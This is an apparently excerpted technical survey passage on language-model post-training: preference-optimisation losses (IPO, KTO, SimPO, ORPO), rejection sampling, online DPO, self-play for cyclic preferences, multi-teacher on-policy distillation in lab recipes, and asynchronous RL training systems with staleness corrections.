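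In the scaling experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation. Razin and colleagues still found that chosen responses lost probability under IPO. Like DPO, IPO also depends on the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than IPO's target, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly even when the loss is zero. In the earlier example with a reference log ratio of −8, adding IPO's target of 5 would leave the policy's log ratio at −3.

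**Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO)** drops the requirement for pairs. It needs only a good or bad label for each response, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which many products already collect. The loss is

good response: w₊ · (1 − σ(β · ℓ − z))

bad response: w₋ · (1 − σ(z − β · ℓ))

The reference point z is based on the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. Training pushes the implicit reward of good responses above z and that of bad responses below it. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the idea to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses. In prospect theory, losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, and KTO's separate weights w₊ and w₋ allow for this asymmetry. Thumbs ratings can be biased towards agreeable answers, and KTO does not correct for this.

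**Simple preference optimisation (SimPO)** drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log probability per token:

loss = −log σ((β/|y_c|) · log π(y_c | x) − (β/|y_r|) · log π(y_r | x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens and γ is the margin by which the chosen response's score has to exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log probability of −0.8, and the rejected one has 50 tokens with an average of −0.9. Their totals are −160 and −45, so comparing totals would heavily favour the shorter, rejected response, while the averages slightly favour the chosen one. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the scores are −1.6 and −1.8, their difference minus γ is −0.3, and the loss is 0.85.

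*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes SimPO's division by length as a remedy for DPO's tendency towards long answers. SimPO also avoids the problem of a poor reference model, but Yang and colleagues point out that it no longer follows from the RLHF objective. Its loss does not directly penalise distance from the starting model.

**Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** also drops the reference model, along with the assumption that SFT has to come first. It adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss:

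loss = SFT loss on the chosen response − λ · log σ(log(odds_c / odds_r)), where odds = p / (1 − p)

For each response, p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If p is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and their ratio is 1.5. The preference term is then 0.51 before it is multiplied by λ. The SFT term raises the chosen response's probability directly, which counteracts likelihood displacement. The preference term adds a signal against the rejected response, which SFT alone lacks.

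Yang and colleagues included all four variants in their test with the undamaged reference. The length-corrected win rate was 13.5% before training, 25.1% after DPO, 25.9% after SimPO, 20.4% after IPO, 17.4% after KTO and 17.3% after ORPO. The main advantages of KTO and ORPO were of little use in this test, because paired data was available and the starting model had already gone through SFT.

### What the simpler methods save

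The table extends the earlier estimate of the memory PPO needs for weights, based on 7-billion-parameter models, to the other methods.

| Method | Models in memory | Weights | New responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, reference, reward, value | 56 GB | yes |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy, reference, reward | 42 GB | yes |
| DPO, IPO, KTO | policy, reference | 28 GB | no |
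| SimPO, ORPO | policy | 14 GB | no |

DPO's memory use can also fall to 14 GB. Because the dataset and the reference model are both fixed, a developer can compute the reference probabilities once, store them and remove the reference model before training.

DPO often saves more time by not generating responses during training than by avoiding the extra models PPO uses. A language model writes a response one token at a time, but it can process an existing response in a single pass. DPO needs only such passes over the two responses in each pair, followed by an ordinary gradient update. Gopalan and colleagues note that PPO also requires tuning settings such as the clipping range. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

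Offline DPO can use only prompts that come with a labelled pair, whereas RLHF can use prompts without human labels, as InstructGPT's training did. A developer can have the current policy write new pairs and ask a person or a judge model to label them, but that brings back much of the generation and scoring that offline DPO avoids.

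## Rejection sampling, online DPO and distillation from specialist models

Several methods train on fresh samples from the policy, as PPO and GRPO do, but use a loss about as simple as that of SFT or DPO. By 2026, many published recipes depended on one of these methods, distillation from specialist models.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling turns best-of-n into a training method:

1. The policy writes n responses to each prompt.
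2. A reward model scores them, or a program checks them.
3. The developer keeps the best response to each prompt and discards the rest.
4. SFT trains the policy on the responses that remain.
5. The new policy writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

With 10,000 prompts and n = 16, the policy generates 160,000 responses and trains on 10,000 of them. Ordinary SFT software can do the training, and afterwards the model needs to generate only one response per prompt.

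The KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, also measures how far one round can move the policy. If u is a response's rank by score among all possible responses to a prompt, scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then picking the best of n makes that response n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives the KL divergence, which is 1.84 for n = 16. The top response then becomes 16 times as likely, the largest possible increase, while a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

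The formula is exact only if no two responses tie, and is otherwise an upper bound. If half the responses to a mathematics problem are correct and all correct ones score the same, selection roughly doubles the probability of each correct response, which gives a KL of about 0.69. If SFT reproduced the selected distribution perfectly, a second round with n = 16 would be equivalent to best-of-256, with a KL of up to 4.55. In practice, SFT doesn't reproduce it perfectly, so the bound describes the training data better than the resulting model.

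With pass-or-fail rewards, the first update on the correct responses is a policy gradient update with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. Wrong responses don't affect this update, whereas GRPO would lower their probabilities. Rejection sampling also inherits the reward model's errors, and best-of-n selection is one of the two processes in which Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation.

### Online DPO and groups of two

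Online DPO keeps the rejected response and trains the policy to favor the preferred one over it. The policy generates two responses to a prompt, a reward model or judge model picks the better one, and the DPO loss is computed on the pair. In the iterative version, the policy generates a large set of pairs, trains on all of them and then generates a new set. Semi-online DPO falls between the two and refreshes the pairs every few updates.

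The difference from GRPO is smaller than the formulas suggest. Suppose GRPO samples two responses with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Rewards of 0.81 and 0.80 would give the same advantages. With two responses, GRPO therefore uses only the ranking, as DPO does. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, the two updates are

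GRPO: ½ · (∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x))

DPO: β · σ(−margin) · (∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x))

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of this for larger groups with pass-or-fail rewards. If m of K responses pass and n fail, GRPO's update is √(mn)/K times the difference between the average gradients of the passing and failing responses.

DPO and GRPO share a direction but are not equivalent. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy learns a pair, and its margin depends on the reference model. GRPO's weight stays at ½ for every pair with unequal rewards, so without a KL penalty nothing limits how far it moves the policy.

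A 2025 paper, *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, used this connection to argue for very small groups. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), groups of two performed as well as groups of 16 while using an eighth as many responses. The guide adds that pairs work best when the policy solves between 30% and 70% of the problems. At a success rate of 5%, both responses fail in 90% of pairs, whereas all 16 fail in 44% of the larger groups.

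### Preferences that run in a circle

DPO, online or not, still assumes that each response has a score and that higher scores tend to win. Pooled human preferences can break that assumption even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of labellers rank a short, a detailed and a funny answer to the same question:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | detailed | funny |
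| 2 | detailed | funny | short |
| 3 | funny | short | detailed |

Two thirds of labellers prefer a short answer to a detailed one, two thirds prefer the detailed answer to a funny one, and two thirds prefer the funny answer to the short one. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent all three preferences, because it would have to score the short answer above the detailed one, the detailed one above the funny one, and the funny one above the short one. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% preference in each comparison.

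The result also depends on which pairs the labellers see. If they never compare funny with short, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly with gaps of 0.69 and predicts that 80% of people prefer short to funny, when only 33% do. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses DPO's optimum as a function of both the preferences and the distribution of sampled responses.

Game-based methods replace the score with a contest between policies. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against an opponent that always writes the short answer, its funny answers win two thirds of the contests, its short ones half and its detailed ones a third, so it wins half overall.

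Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. A preference model reads two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. The policy then trains to beat an opponent that mixes the policy itself with the reference model. Self-play preference optimisation, from 2024, uses the current policy as the opponent:

new π(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(η · P(y beats π))

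Here η sets the step size. If the policy writes the short answer 50% of the time, the detailed one 30% and the funny one 20%, their chances of beating a response from the policy are 0.52, 0.45 and 0.53. The funny answer is the rarest, but its probability grows by the largest factor because it beats the most common answer. In practice, the method samples several responses, estimates their win rates and fits the log ratios with a squared error.

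*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* showed that IPO can reach the same kind of equilibrium if both responses come from the current policy and a preference model labels them. In a pure cycle, however, self-play can keep switching from one answer to the next, and its guarantee covers only the average of the policies from all rounds. The equilibrium also leaves the labellers' disagreement unresolved, and in the example each labeller gets their least favourite answer a third of the time.

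### A teacher's probabilities as the signal

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's behaviour. Usually, the teacher generates responses and the student trains on them with SFT. As in SFT on human demonstrations, the student never trains on its own tokens.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses. The teacher reads each one in a single pass, which gives the teacher's probability for every token, and the advantage of a token is

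A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the student gives it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 1.1. The advantage is zero when both models give the token the same probability. Unlike GRPO, the method can give tokens in the same response different advantages. It needs only one response per prompt, because it compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, whereas GRPO compares responses within a group.

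The average of this advantage over the student's own tokens is −KL(π ‖ π_teacher), the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising a divergence of the same form, KL(π ‖ π*), so on-policy distillation replaces the ideal policy π* with a trained specialist.

Reverse KL penalises the student heavily for writing what the teacher would not, but only lightly for leaving out what the teacher would write. If the teacher splits its probability evenly between two good answers and the student writes only one of them, the reverse KL is 0.69. The forward KL, which averages over the teacher's responses, is infinite. Some developers still prefer the forward direction. *Micius-Flash* (2026) applies it to the student's own rollouts, using the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position.

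### Merging specialists into one model

A lab that wants a model to be good at mathematics, coding, search and conversation can train a specialist for each and then distil them into one student. Each prompt goes to the specialist for its domain. This method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and Xiaomi introduced it with the 309-billion-parameter model MiMo-V2-Flash.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a method meant to avoid a "see-saw", in which training one skill damages another. After a shared SFT stage, Xiaomi trained separate teachers for tasks including search, coding, tool use, mathematics and safety, then distilled them into the SFT model. By default, the method adds a reward-based advantage to the teacher's signal. In areas with no better specialist, a frozen copy of the student served as the teacher. The student's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose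 from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above the mathematics teacher's 93.9%. But on creative writing, where the student was its own teacher, its score on a judge-based benchmark fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek entirely replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten specialist models, each trained with SFT and GRPO. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, it replaced separate scoring models with the policy itself, which scored responses against rubrics. This approach needed only a small set of human annotations.

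NVIDIA kept mixed reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 Ultra but found it was no longer enough. As the mixture grew to include more kinds of task, each had fewer examples per batch and a weaker training signal. The company therefore trained more than ten specialists and distilled them in two rounds, initializing some second-round teachers from the first-round student. Human preferences enter through a chat teacher trained with several rounds of RLHF. Larger policies had become better at exploiting smaller reward models, so NVIDIA built this teacher's generative reward model from Ultra itself.

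Some of the results in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) are:

| Benchmark | Before distillation | After two rounds | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Part of the BrowseComp gain depended on a light round of SFT that NVIDIA gave the student before distillation, using data like the teacher's. Without this warm-up, the score reached only 33.0. NVIDIA's comparison has no run with the warm-up alone, so the separate contribution of each step is unclear.

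### Why labs adopted it

The organisational reasons are at least as strong as the technical ones. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOPD* that teams can develop specialists in parallel, each with its own rewards and settings. If a coding run fails, only the coding team has to restart. The teachers also add little training time, because they can process finished responses while the student generates others.

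Ma and colleagues, most of them at Xiaomi, also ran the most direct comparison with the alternatives. They started every method from the same 30-billion-parameter SFT model and measured how much of the gap between it and the specialists each method closed:

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains at once | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
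| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' responses | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |

Distillation's lead over mixed reinforcement learning is small. It is less than 0.2 points of accuracy in mathematics and 1.6 points in software, or eight of the benchmark's 500 tasks on a single evaluation. Distillation needed about 30,000 samples to reach the specialist's level in software, against at least 150,000 for mixed training, but the 30,000 excludes the roughly 150,000 responses used to train the software specialist.

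Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, report more favourable results from training one domain after another. In their 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, later stages rarely damaged earlier skills, and starting with RLHF improved reasoning as well as style. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, saw mathematics performance decline during the software stage. The two studies used different models, data and stage orders, and each team was testing its own method.

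### What a student cannot learn this way

A stronger teacher can make the student worse. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a separately trained model of 235 billion parameters, the student's average accuracy on two AIME competitions fell from 50.0% before distillation to 48.6%, whereas it reached 58.4% with its own specialist. The larger model's probabilities were much further from the student's from the start than the specialist's were, so most of its signal was negative. A larger teacher can still help, however. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that distillation from a larger model, Muse Spark, improved the results of later reinforcement learning.

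The teacher can only score what the student generates, which limits what the student can learn. NVIDIA gives this explanation for the tiny gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the specialist teacher had trained on extra reasoning data that the student never received. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) isolated the effect with synthetic tasks. When the teacher had learned a procedure that the student lacked, the share of exactly correct student responses rose from near zero to above 95% in all four models tested. When the teacher had learned facts that the student lacked, that share never exceeded about 30%. The student spread its probability over candidate answers it could not distinguish.

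*Open-MOPD* (2026) found that merging transferred some skills much better than others, even when every prompt reached the right teacher. The loss is summed over tokens, so domains with long responses make up a larger share of the training than of the prompts.

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. DeepSeek matches the teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary, because it considers the signal from sampled tokens alone too noisy and often unstable. NVIDIA tried matching the whole distribution or only the most likely tokens, and got worse results on some agent tasks. Ma and colleagues found that the choice made little difference when the teachers were trained from the same starting point as the student. For a small document-reading model, the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) favours matching several likely tokens, while *Motif 3* (2026) merged seven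 specialists using only the sampled token. These results may not hold for other models.

### How published recipes combined the methods

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how labs have arranged these steps. The table follows their account for the models up to 2025 and the labs' own reports for most of the later ones:

| Model | Post-training |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | SFT, then repeated rounds of rejection sampling and PPO |
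| Llama 3 (2024) | six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | a little SFT, reinforcement learning for reasoning, SFT on selected samples, more reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Tülu 3's three steps, adapted for reasoning |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | SFT, specialists, distillation |
| GLM-5 (2026) | SFT, three stages of reinforcement learning, distillation from earlier checkpoints |
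| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | specialists, distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | SFT, mixed reinforcement learning, two rounds of distillation |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | three specialists, SFT on their responses, more reinforcement learning |

For Llama 3, Meta dropped online reinforcement learning and used the reward model only to filter samples. DeepSeek, by contrast, used large-scale reinforcement learning as the main source of improvement in DeepSeek-R1, and used SFT to consolidate the results.

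The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5 for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation in turn, rather than training specialists in parallel. Earlier skills faded along the way. To restore them, Z.ai also used on-policy distillation from several teachers, but these teachers were checkpoints from the earlier stages (*GLM-5*, 2026).

In *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI rejects distillation from other companies' models on the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It trained three specialists of its own, one for science and mathematics, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. It merged them with SFT on their responses, followed by a round of reinforcement learning that, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, was meant to reduce needless refusals and improve safety and style.

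### What a lab's choice proves

DeepSeek-V4, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, shows that distilling from ten teachers can be practical for very large models. This is not evidence that mixed reinforcement learning would have produced a worse model, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture and the pretraining data, and no lab reports training a model of this size twice to compare recipes. Even a large gain between the SFT model and the final one would be weak evidence of what another method would have achieved with the same computation.

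Labs also choose methods for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the software they already have or how they divide work between teams. If a lab doesn't mention a method, that is even weaker evidence about the method's quality, because companies do not publish every step. Lambert and Timbers, for example, found no mention of multi-teacher distillation for Kimi K2.5. Choices can differ even within one company's model family. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used multi-teacher distillation for Super but not for Lightning.

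## Distributed and asynchronous training

An online method needs new responses throughout training, and generating them usually takes longer than learning from them. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation takes more than 70% of total training time. How developers divide the two jobs among machines therefore largely determines how long a run takes. It can also change what the policy learns, because the fastest arrangements train the policy on responses generated with older versions of its weights.

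### Why machines stand idle

In synchronous training, the policy generates a whole batch of responses and the algorithm updates the weights before the next batch begins. Each update therefore has to wait for the slowest response in the batch. Suppose eight machines generate one response each, and seven finish in one minute while the eighth takes five. The machines work for 12 of the 40 available machine-minutes, or 30% of the time.

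Response lengths in reasoning tasks can be more uneven than that. Lu and colleagues cite cases where the longest response was over 20 times the median length. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the longest 1% of responses were at least ten times the median length, both on a public set of mathematics problems and in the production runs of the Chinese company Meituan.

Adding more machines does little about this. GPUs, the processors that run these models, write many responses at once. For each new token, a GPU must read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one response as for a hundred. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found that the output of a 7-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA H100 rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous responses, up to 128. Splitting a small batch over twice as many GPUs therefore halves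 the number of responses on each GPU but barely speeds up each response.

Some remedies keep training synchronous. Lu and colleagues sent each prompt to whichever GPU was free, started 16 extra prompts and stopped generating as soon as enough useful groups of responses were complete. In one setting, this cut the average generation time per step from 125 seconds to 37. Hu and colleagues object to methods that drop unfinished responses, because long responses often contain the reasoning that hard problems require. Dropping them also biases a group's average reward, which GRPO uses as its baseline, towards short answers.

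### Two copies of the policy

Generation and training also run best on different software. Training libraries split the weights, gradients and optimiser state across many GPUs. Generation libraries add new prompts to the batch as earlier responses finish and manage the key–value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute them for each new one. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the generation library vLLM was 12 times faster than Hugging Face's transformers, a popular training library, at generating 128-token responses with a 7-billion-parameter model.

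Developers therefore keep two copies of the policy, one in each kind of software, and send new weights from the trainer to the generator after an update. In *HybridFlow* (2024), both copies use the same GPUs in turn. Training and generation divide the weights among GPUs differently, so the system has to regroup the weights at every switch. HybridFlow does this without storing redundant copies of them and with much less communication. It ran 1.53 to 20.57 times as fast as earlier RLHF systems, depending on the model and the cluster.

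OpenRLHF, another open-source system, gives each job its own GPUs. This avoids the switching, but as Noukhovitch and colleagues point out, in lockstep training one group of GPUs sits idle while the other works. Running both groups at once would fix this, but the model would then train on responses generated with earlier weights.

### How much old data a method can stand

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the effect of old responses before building such a system. On the Reddit summarisation task, they relabelled the human comparisons with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model. A smaller reward model, trained on those labels, scored the responses of a 410-million-parameter policy during training. They then used the gold model to measure how often the policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

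Each run made 256 updates, each on a mini-batch of 512 responses. The runs differed in N, the number of mini-batches the policy generated before updates resumed. With N = 1, every update used responses from the current weights. With N = 64, the policy generated responses only four times, and the last update of each round used responses generated 63 updates earlier.

PPO did best at N = 1 and almost as well at N = 2, then got steadily worse as N increased further. But all the runs fell on the same curve of win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. Old data slowed PPO's progress along that curve without increasing the KL divergence needed to reach a given win rate.

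The results depended heavily on the loss function. PPO performed best when training was fully on-policy, but both PPO and a version of RLOO modified for old data lost much of their performance as N grew. Online DPO degraded least, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Because online DPO uses two responses per prompt and PPO uses one, the team also tried generating two responses and running SFT on the better one. That method degraded too, which suggests that online DPO is more robust because it contrasts the responses, not merely because it has a second one.

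Larger policies were less affected by old data. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even the N = 64 run of online DPO ended close to the best result. A larger reward model reduced over-optimisation but did not make the policy less sensitive to old data.

The asynchronous system that followed limited staleness to one step. While the generator writes a batch with the current weights, the trainer learns from the previous batch. In the largest test, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 human-written demonstrations, trained a reward model on GPT-4o's preferences, and ran online DPO on eight H100s, using one for generation and seven for training. GPT-4o preferred the asynchronously trained chatbot's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time, the same rate as for a chatbot trained synchronously on the same GPUs. The rate for the model fine-tuned only on the demonstrations was 31.8%.

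The paper's headline result is that asynchronous training cut the run from 230 minutes to 142, a saving of 38%, but its appendix gives 213 and 154 minutes, a saving of 28%. The step times support the smaller figure. In lockstep, each step took 54 seconds, with 21 for generation and 33 for training. Overlapping the two cut this to 39 seconds, which is also a 28% saving. Perfect overlap would have taken 33 seconds, but the two processes had to exchange weights and competed within the same Python program. PPO's win rate was also nearly unchanged in this test, at 53.0% in lockstep and 52.6% asynchronously.

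An earlier 25% reduction in training time for a 2.8-billion-parameter summariser is harder to interpret. The synchronous run generated text with the slow training library, while the asynchronous run used vLLM, so the faster software probably accounts for some of the difference.

Overlapping generation and training also leaves some GPUs idle if one is slower than the other. When training was slower, Noukhovitch and colleagues used the idle generation GPUs to produce four responses per prompt, then trained on the best and the worst. This reached the same win rate in half as many updates, but with a higher KL.

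### Letting generation run without pauses

A system that stays one batch behind still waits for the longest response in each batch. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, removed this wait. Their generators start a new response whenever an old one finishes, and the trainer makes an update whenever enough responses have arrived. A cap prevents the generators from running too far ahead:

⌊(number of responses started − 1) / batch size⌋ ≤ updates made + η

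Here η is the maximum staleness, and the brackets mean rounding down. With a batch size of 512 and η = 4, the generators can have started at most 7,680 responses after ten updates. The trainer has used 5,120 of them, so up to 2,560 are in progress or waiting. Setting η to 0 returns to lockstep training.

When new weights arrive, AReaL interrupts the responses in progress, recomputes their KV caches and continues them with the new weights. One response can therefore contain text from several versions of the policy. Fu and colleagues report that, on mathematics and code, AReaL trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs and reached equal or better final accuracy.

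PipelineRL also changes the weights mid-response, after every update, but keeps the old KV cache. This avoids recomputing the cache, and in tests by Piché and colleagues it moved the sampling distribution only slightly further from the current policy's than recomputing did. The first tokens of a long response may come from weights that are dozens of updates old, while the last come from nearly current ones.

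On 128 H100s, PipelineRL trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates per round of generation. This was the fairest conventional setting available, because training diverged at 64 updates per round. The comparison was partly simulated, since Piché and colleagues imitated the conventional system with their own software and estimated how fast an efficient version would run. They also expect little benefit when all responses have similar lengths or when each GPU already has a large workload. Khatri and colleagues found that PipelineRL's streaming design improved final performance as well as speed.

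DORA, Meituan's system, generates each response with a single version of the policy. It runs several versions at once, up to a fixed limit, each on its own group of GPUs, and retires the oldest when its last response is complete. As an old version's work runs out, its GPUs switch to newer weights, and its unfinished responses move to other GPUs with their caches.

DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as lockstep training with a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs. It processed 1.11 times as many as a system that interrupts responses and resumes them with new weights, but 1.76 times as many when Hu and colleagues ran the interrupting design in another company's open-source software. How well engineers implement a design can therefore matter more than the design. DORA's gains also depend heavily on moving work between GPUs. Without this, generation for a 560-billion-parameter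 model took 2.3 times as long as in lockstep training.

Lu and colleagues' system, ROLL Flash, limits the staleness of each response separately. They give upper bounds on the time per step which show why a small amount of staleness goes a long way:

lockstep: (N/K) · (g + t) + L

asynchronous: (N/K) · (g + t) + L/(α + 1)

Here N is the number of responses per step, K is the number of machines, g and t are the average times to generate a response and to train on it, L is the longest generation time, and α is the limit on staleness. In the example with eight machines, g is 1.5 minutes and L is 5 minutes. If t is 0.5 minutes, the bound on step time is 7 minutes in lockstep and 3.7 minutes with α = 2. Doubling the number of machines lowers these bounds only to 6 and 2.7 minutes, because extra machines shrink only the first term. Real steps can be faster than the bounds, but measurements followed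 the same pattern. In one configuration, a staleness limit of 1 raised throughput by 28% and a limit of 2 raised it by 64%, while higher limits gave no further gain.

The published speed-ups have different baselines:

| System | Speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| One step behind (Noukhovitch and colleagues) | 1.4 to 1.6× | the same GPUs in lockstep, 8B chatbot |
| AReaL (Fu and colleagues) | up to 2.77× | synchronous systems, mathematics and code |
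| PipelineRL (Piché and colleagues) | about 2× | a simulated system with 32 updates per round, mathematics |
| ROLL Flash (Lu and colleagues) | up to 2.24× and 2.72× | synchronous training, mathematics and agent tasks |
| DORA (Hu and colleagues) | 2.12× | lockstep in the same software, 32B model |

Hu and colleagues also report speed-ups of up to 8.2 times with the 32-billion-parameter model and up to 6.2 times on agent tasks in a production run on 4,096 processors. Both figures cover only generation, so the speed-up for a whole run is smaller.

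### Training across distant machines

Generators can be far from the trainer because they exchange little data with it. They receive weights and return text and token probabilities, whereas GPUs that train together must combine gradients at every update. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 reasoning model, was trained this way, using reinforcement learning on machines spread around the world.

Slow connections between distant machines make stale weights unavoidable. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, which takes about eight and a half minutes to send at one gigabit per second. If the trainer makes an update every two minutes, the weights are four updates old when they arrive. According to Fu and colleagues, INTELLECT-2 kept its generators only one or two updates behind but still produced responses in batches, so it still had to wait for the longest response. Such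 a system is useful for gaining access to scattered hardware, but a developer who already has a large cluster gains nothing from spreading training across distant machines.

### Where responses grow old

A cap on staleness treats all delay alike. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide it into two parts:

average staleness = average age of the tokens at completion + updates made since completion

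Suppose version 10 of a policy writes half of a response and version 12 writes the other half. The trainer has reached version 13 when the response is complete and version 18 when it trains on the response. The tokens are on average two updates old at completion and seven updates old at training, because the response waits for five updates in between.

Long responses inevitably become outdated while the policy generates them. The further delay from waiting in a queue is avoidable, and it builds up when generators produce more than the trainer can use. Because the trainer is already busy, this backlog makes all the data it receives older without speeding up training.

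Li and colleagues' method, PACE, sets a target for the number of finished responses in the queue and aims to discard the excess. If 150 are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to reject a third. Rejecting the oldest would mostly remove long responses, and with them the harder problems. When measuring a response's age, PACE therefore counts the time spent waiting in the queue in full, but discounts the age gained during generation if the newer policy still assigns similar probabilities to the beginning of the response.

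In tests on mathematics with Qwen3 models, PACE matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. At equal running time, its average accuracy was 18.7% higher than asynchronous training without the filter. The method discards finished work, so it only makes sense when there is spare generation capacity.

### Correcting for stale samples

Importance ratios, the standard correction for old samples, set how much each response counts. The ratio for a whole response is a product of token ratios, so it varies widely, and a few responses can dominate the update. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

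(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each response's ratio. For eight responses with equal ratios it is 8. If seven have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 9, it is 16²/88, or 2.9, so the batch is about as informative as three fresh responses.

Truncation caps the ratio, as CISPO does for single tokens. A cap of 5, the value Piché and colleagues used, raises the effective sample size in the example to 4.5 but introduces some bias.

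Truncating extreme ratios may only delay training collapse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, compared several ways of clipping or discarding these ratios and found that capping the whole response's ratio at 8 delayed collapse longest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics, with responses up to ten updates old, still collapsed. Its effective sample size fell first, then the gap between the old and current policies widened sharply, and accuracy dropped.

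Decoupled PPO, which AReaL uses, addresses a flaw in the clip. Ordinary PPO uses the policy that wrote the response for two purposes, to correct the sampling and to limit the size of the update. When that policy is old, the limit holds the new policy close to outdated behaviour. Decoupled PPO adds a recent policy, π_recent, for the second purpose:

maximise (π_recent / π_old) · min(u · A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), where u = π / π_recent

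Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 under the old policy that generated it, and that probability has since risen to 0.15. With ε = 0.2, ordinary PPO stops raising the probability at 0.12, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. In decoupled PPO, the ratio u starts at 1, so the probability can rise to 0.18, and the token's contribution is weighted by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. AReaL uses the model weights from just before each training step as π_recent, which requires one extra forward pass to compute the token probabilities.

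Huang and colleagues instead reduce the learning rate, the size of each step in the weights, when a batch is unreliable. They multiply it by the square root of the effective sample size relative to its on-policy value. In the example, 2.9 out of 8 gives a factor of 0.6. Their method, VCPO, also changes the baseline so that responses with large ratios and large gradients count most:

b = Σ w²‖g‖²R / Σ w²‖g‖²

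Here g is the gradient of the response's log probability and R its reward. The baseline lengthens each step by about 19%.

| Task | Lockstep | VCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 38.4%, 143 GPU-hours | 41.9%, 90 GPU-hours |
| MATH-500 | 72.0%, 134 GPU-hours | 71.6%, 93 GPU-hours |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 26.7%, 420 GPU-hours | 27.8%, 169 GPU-hours |

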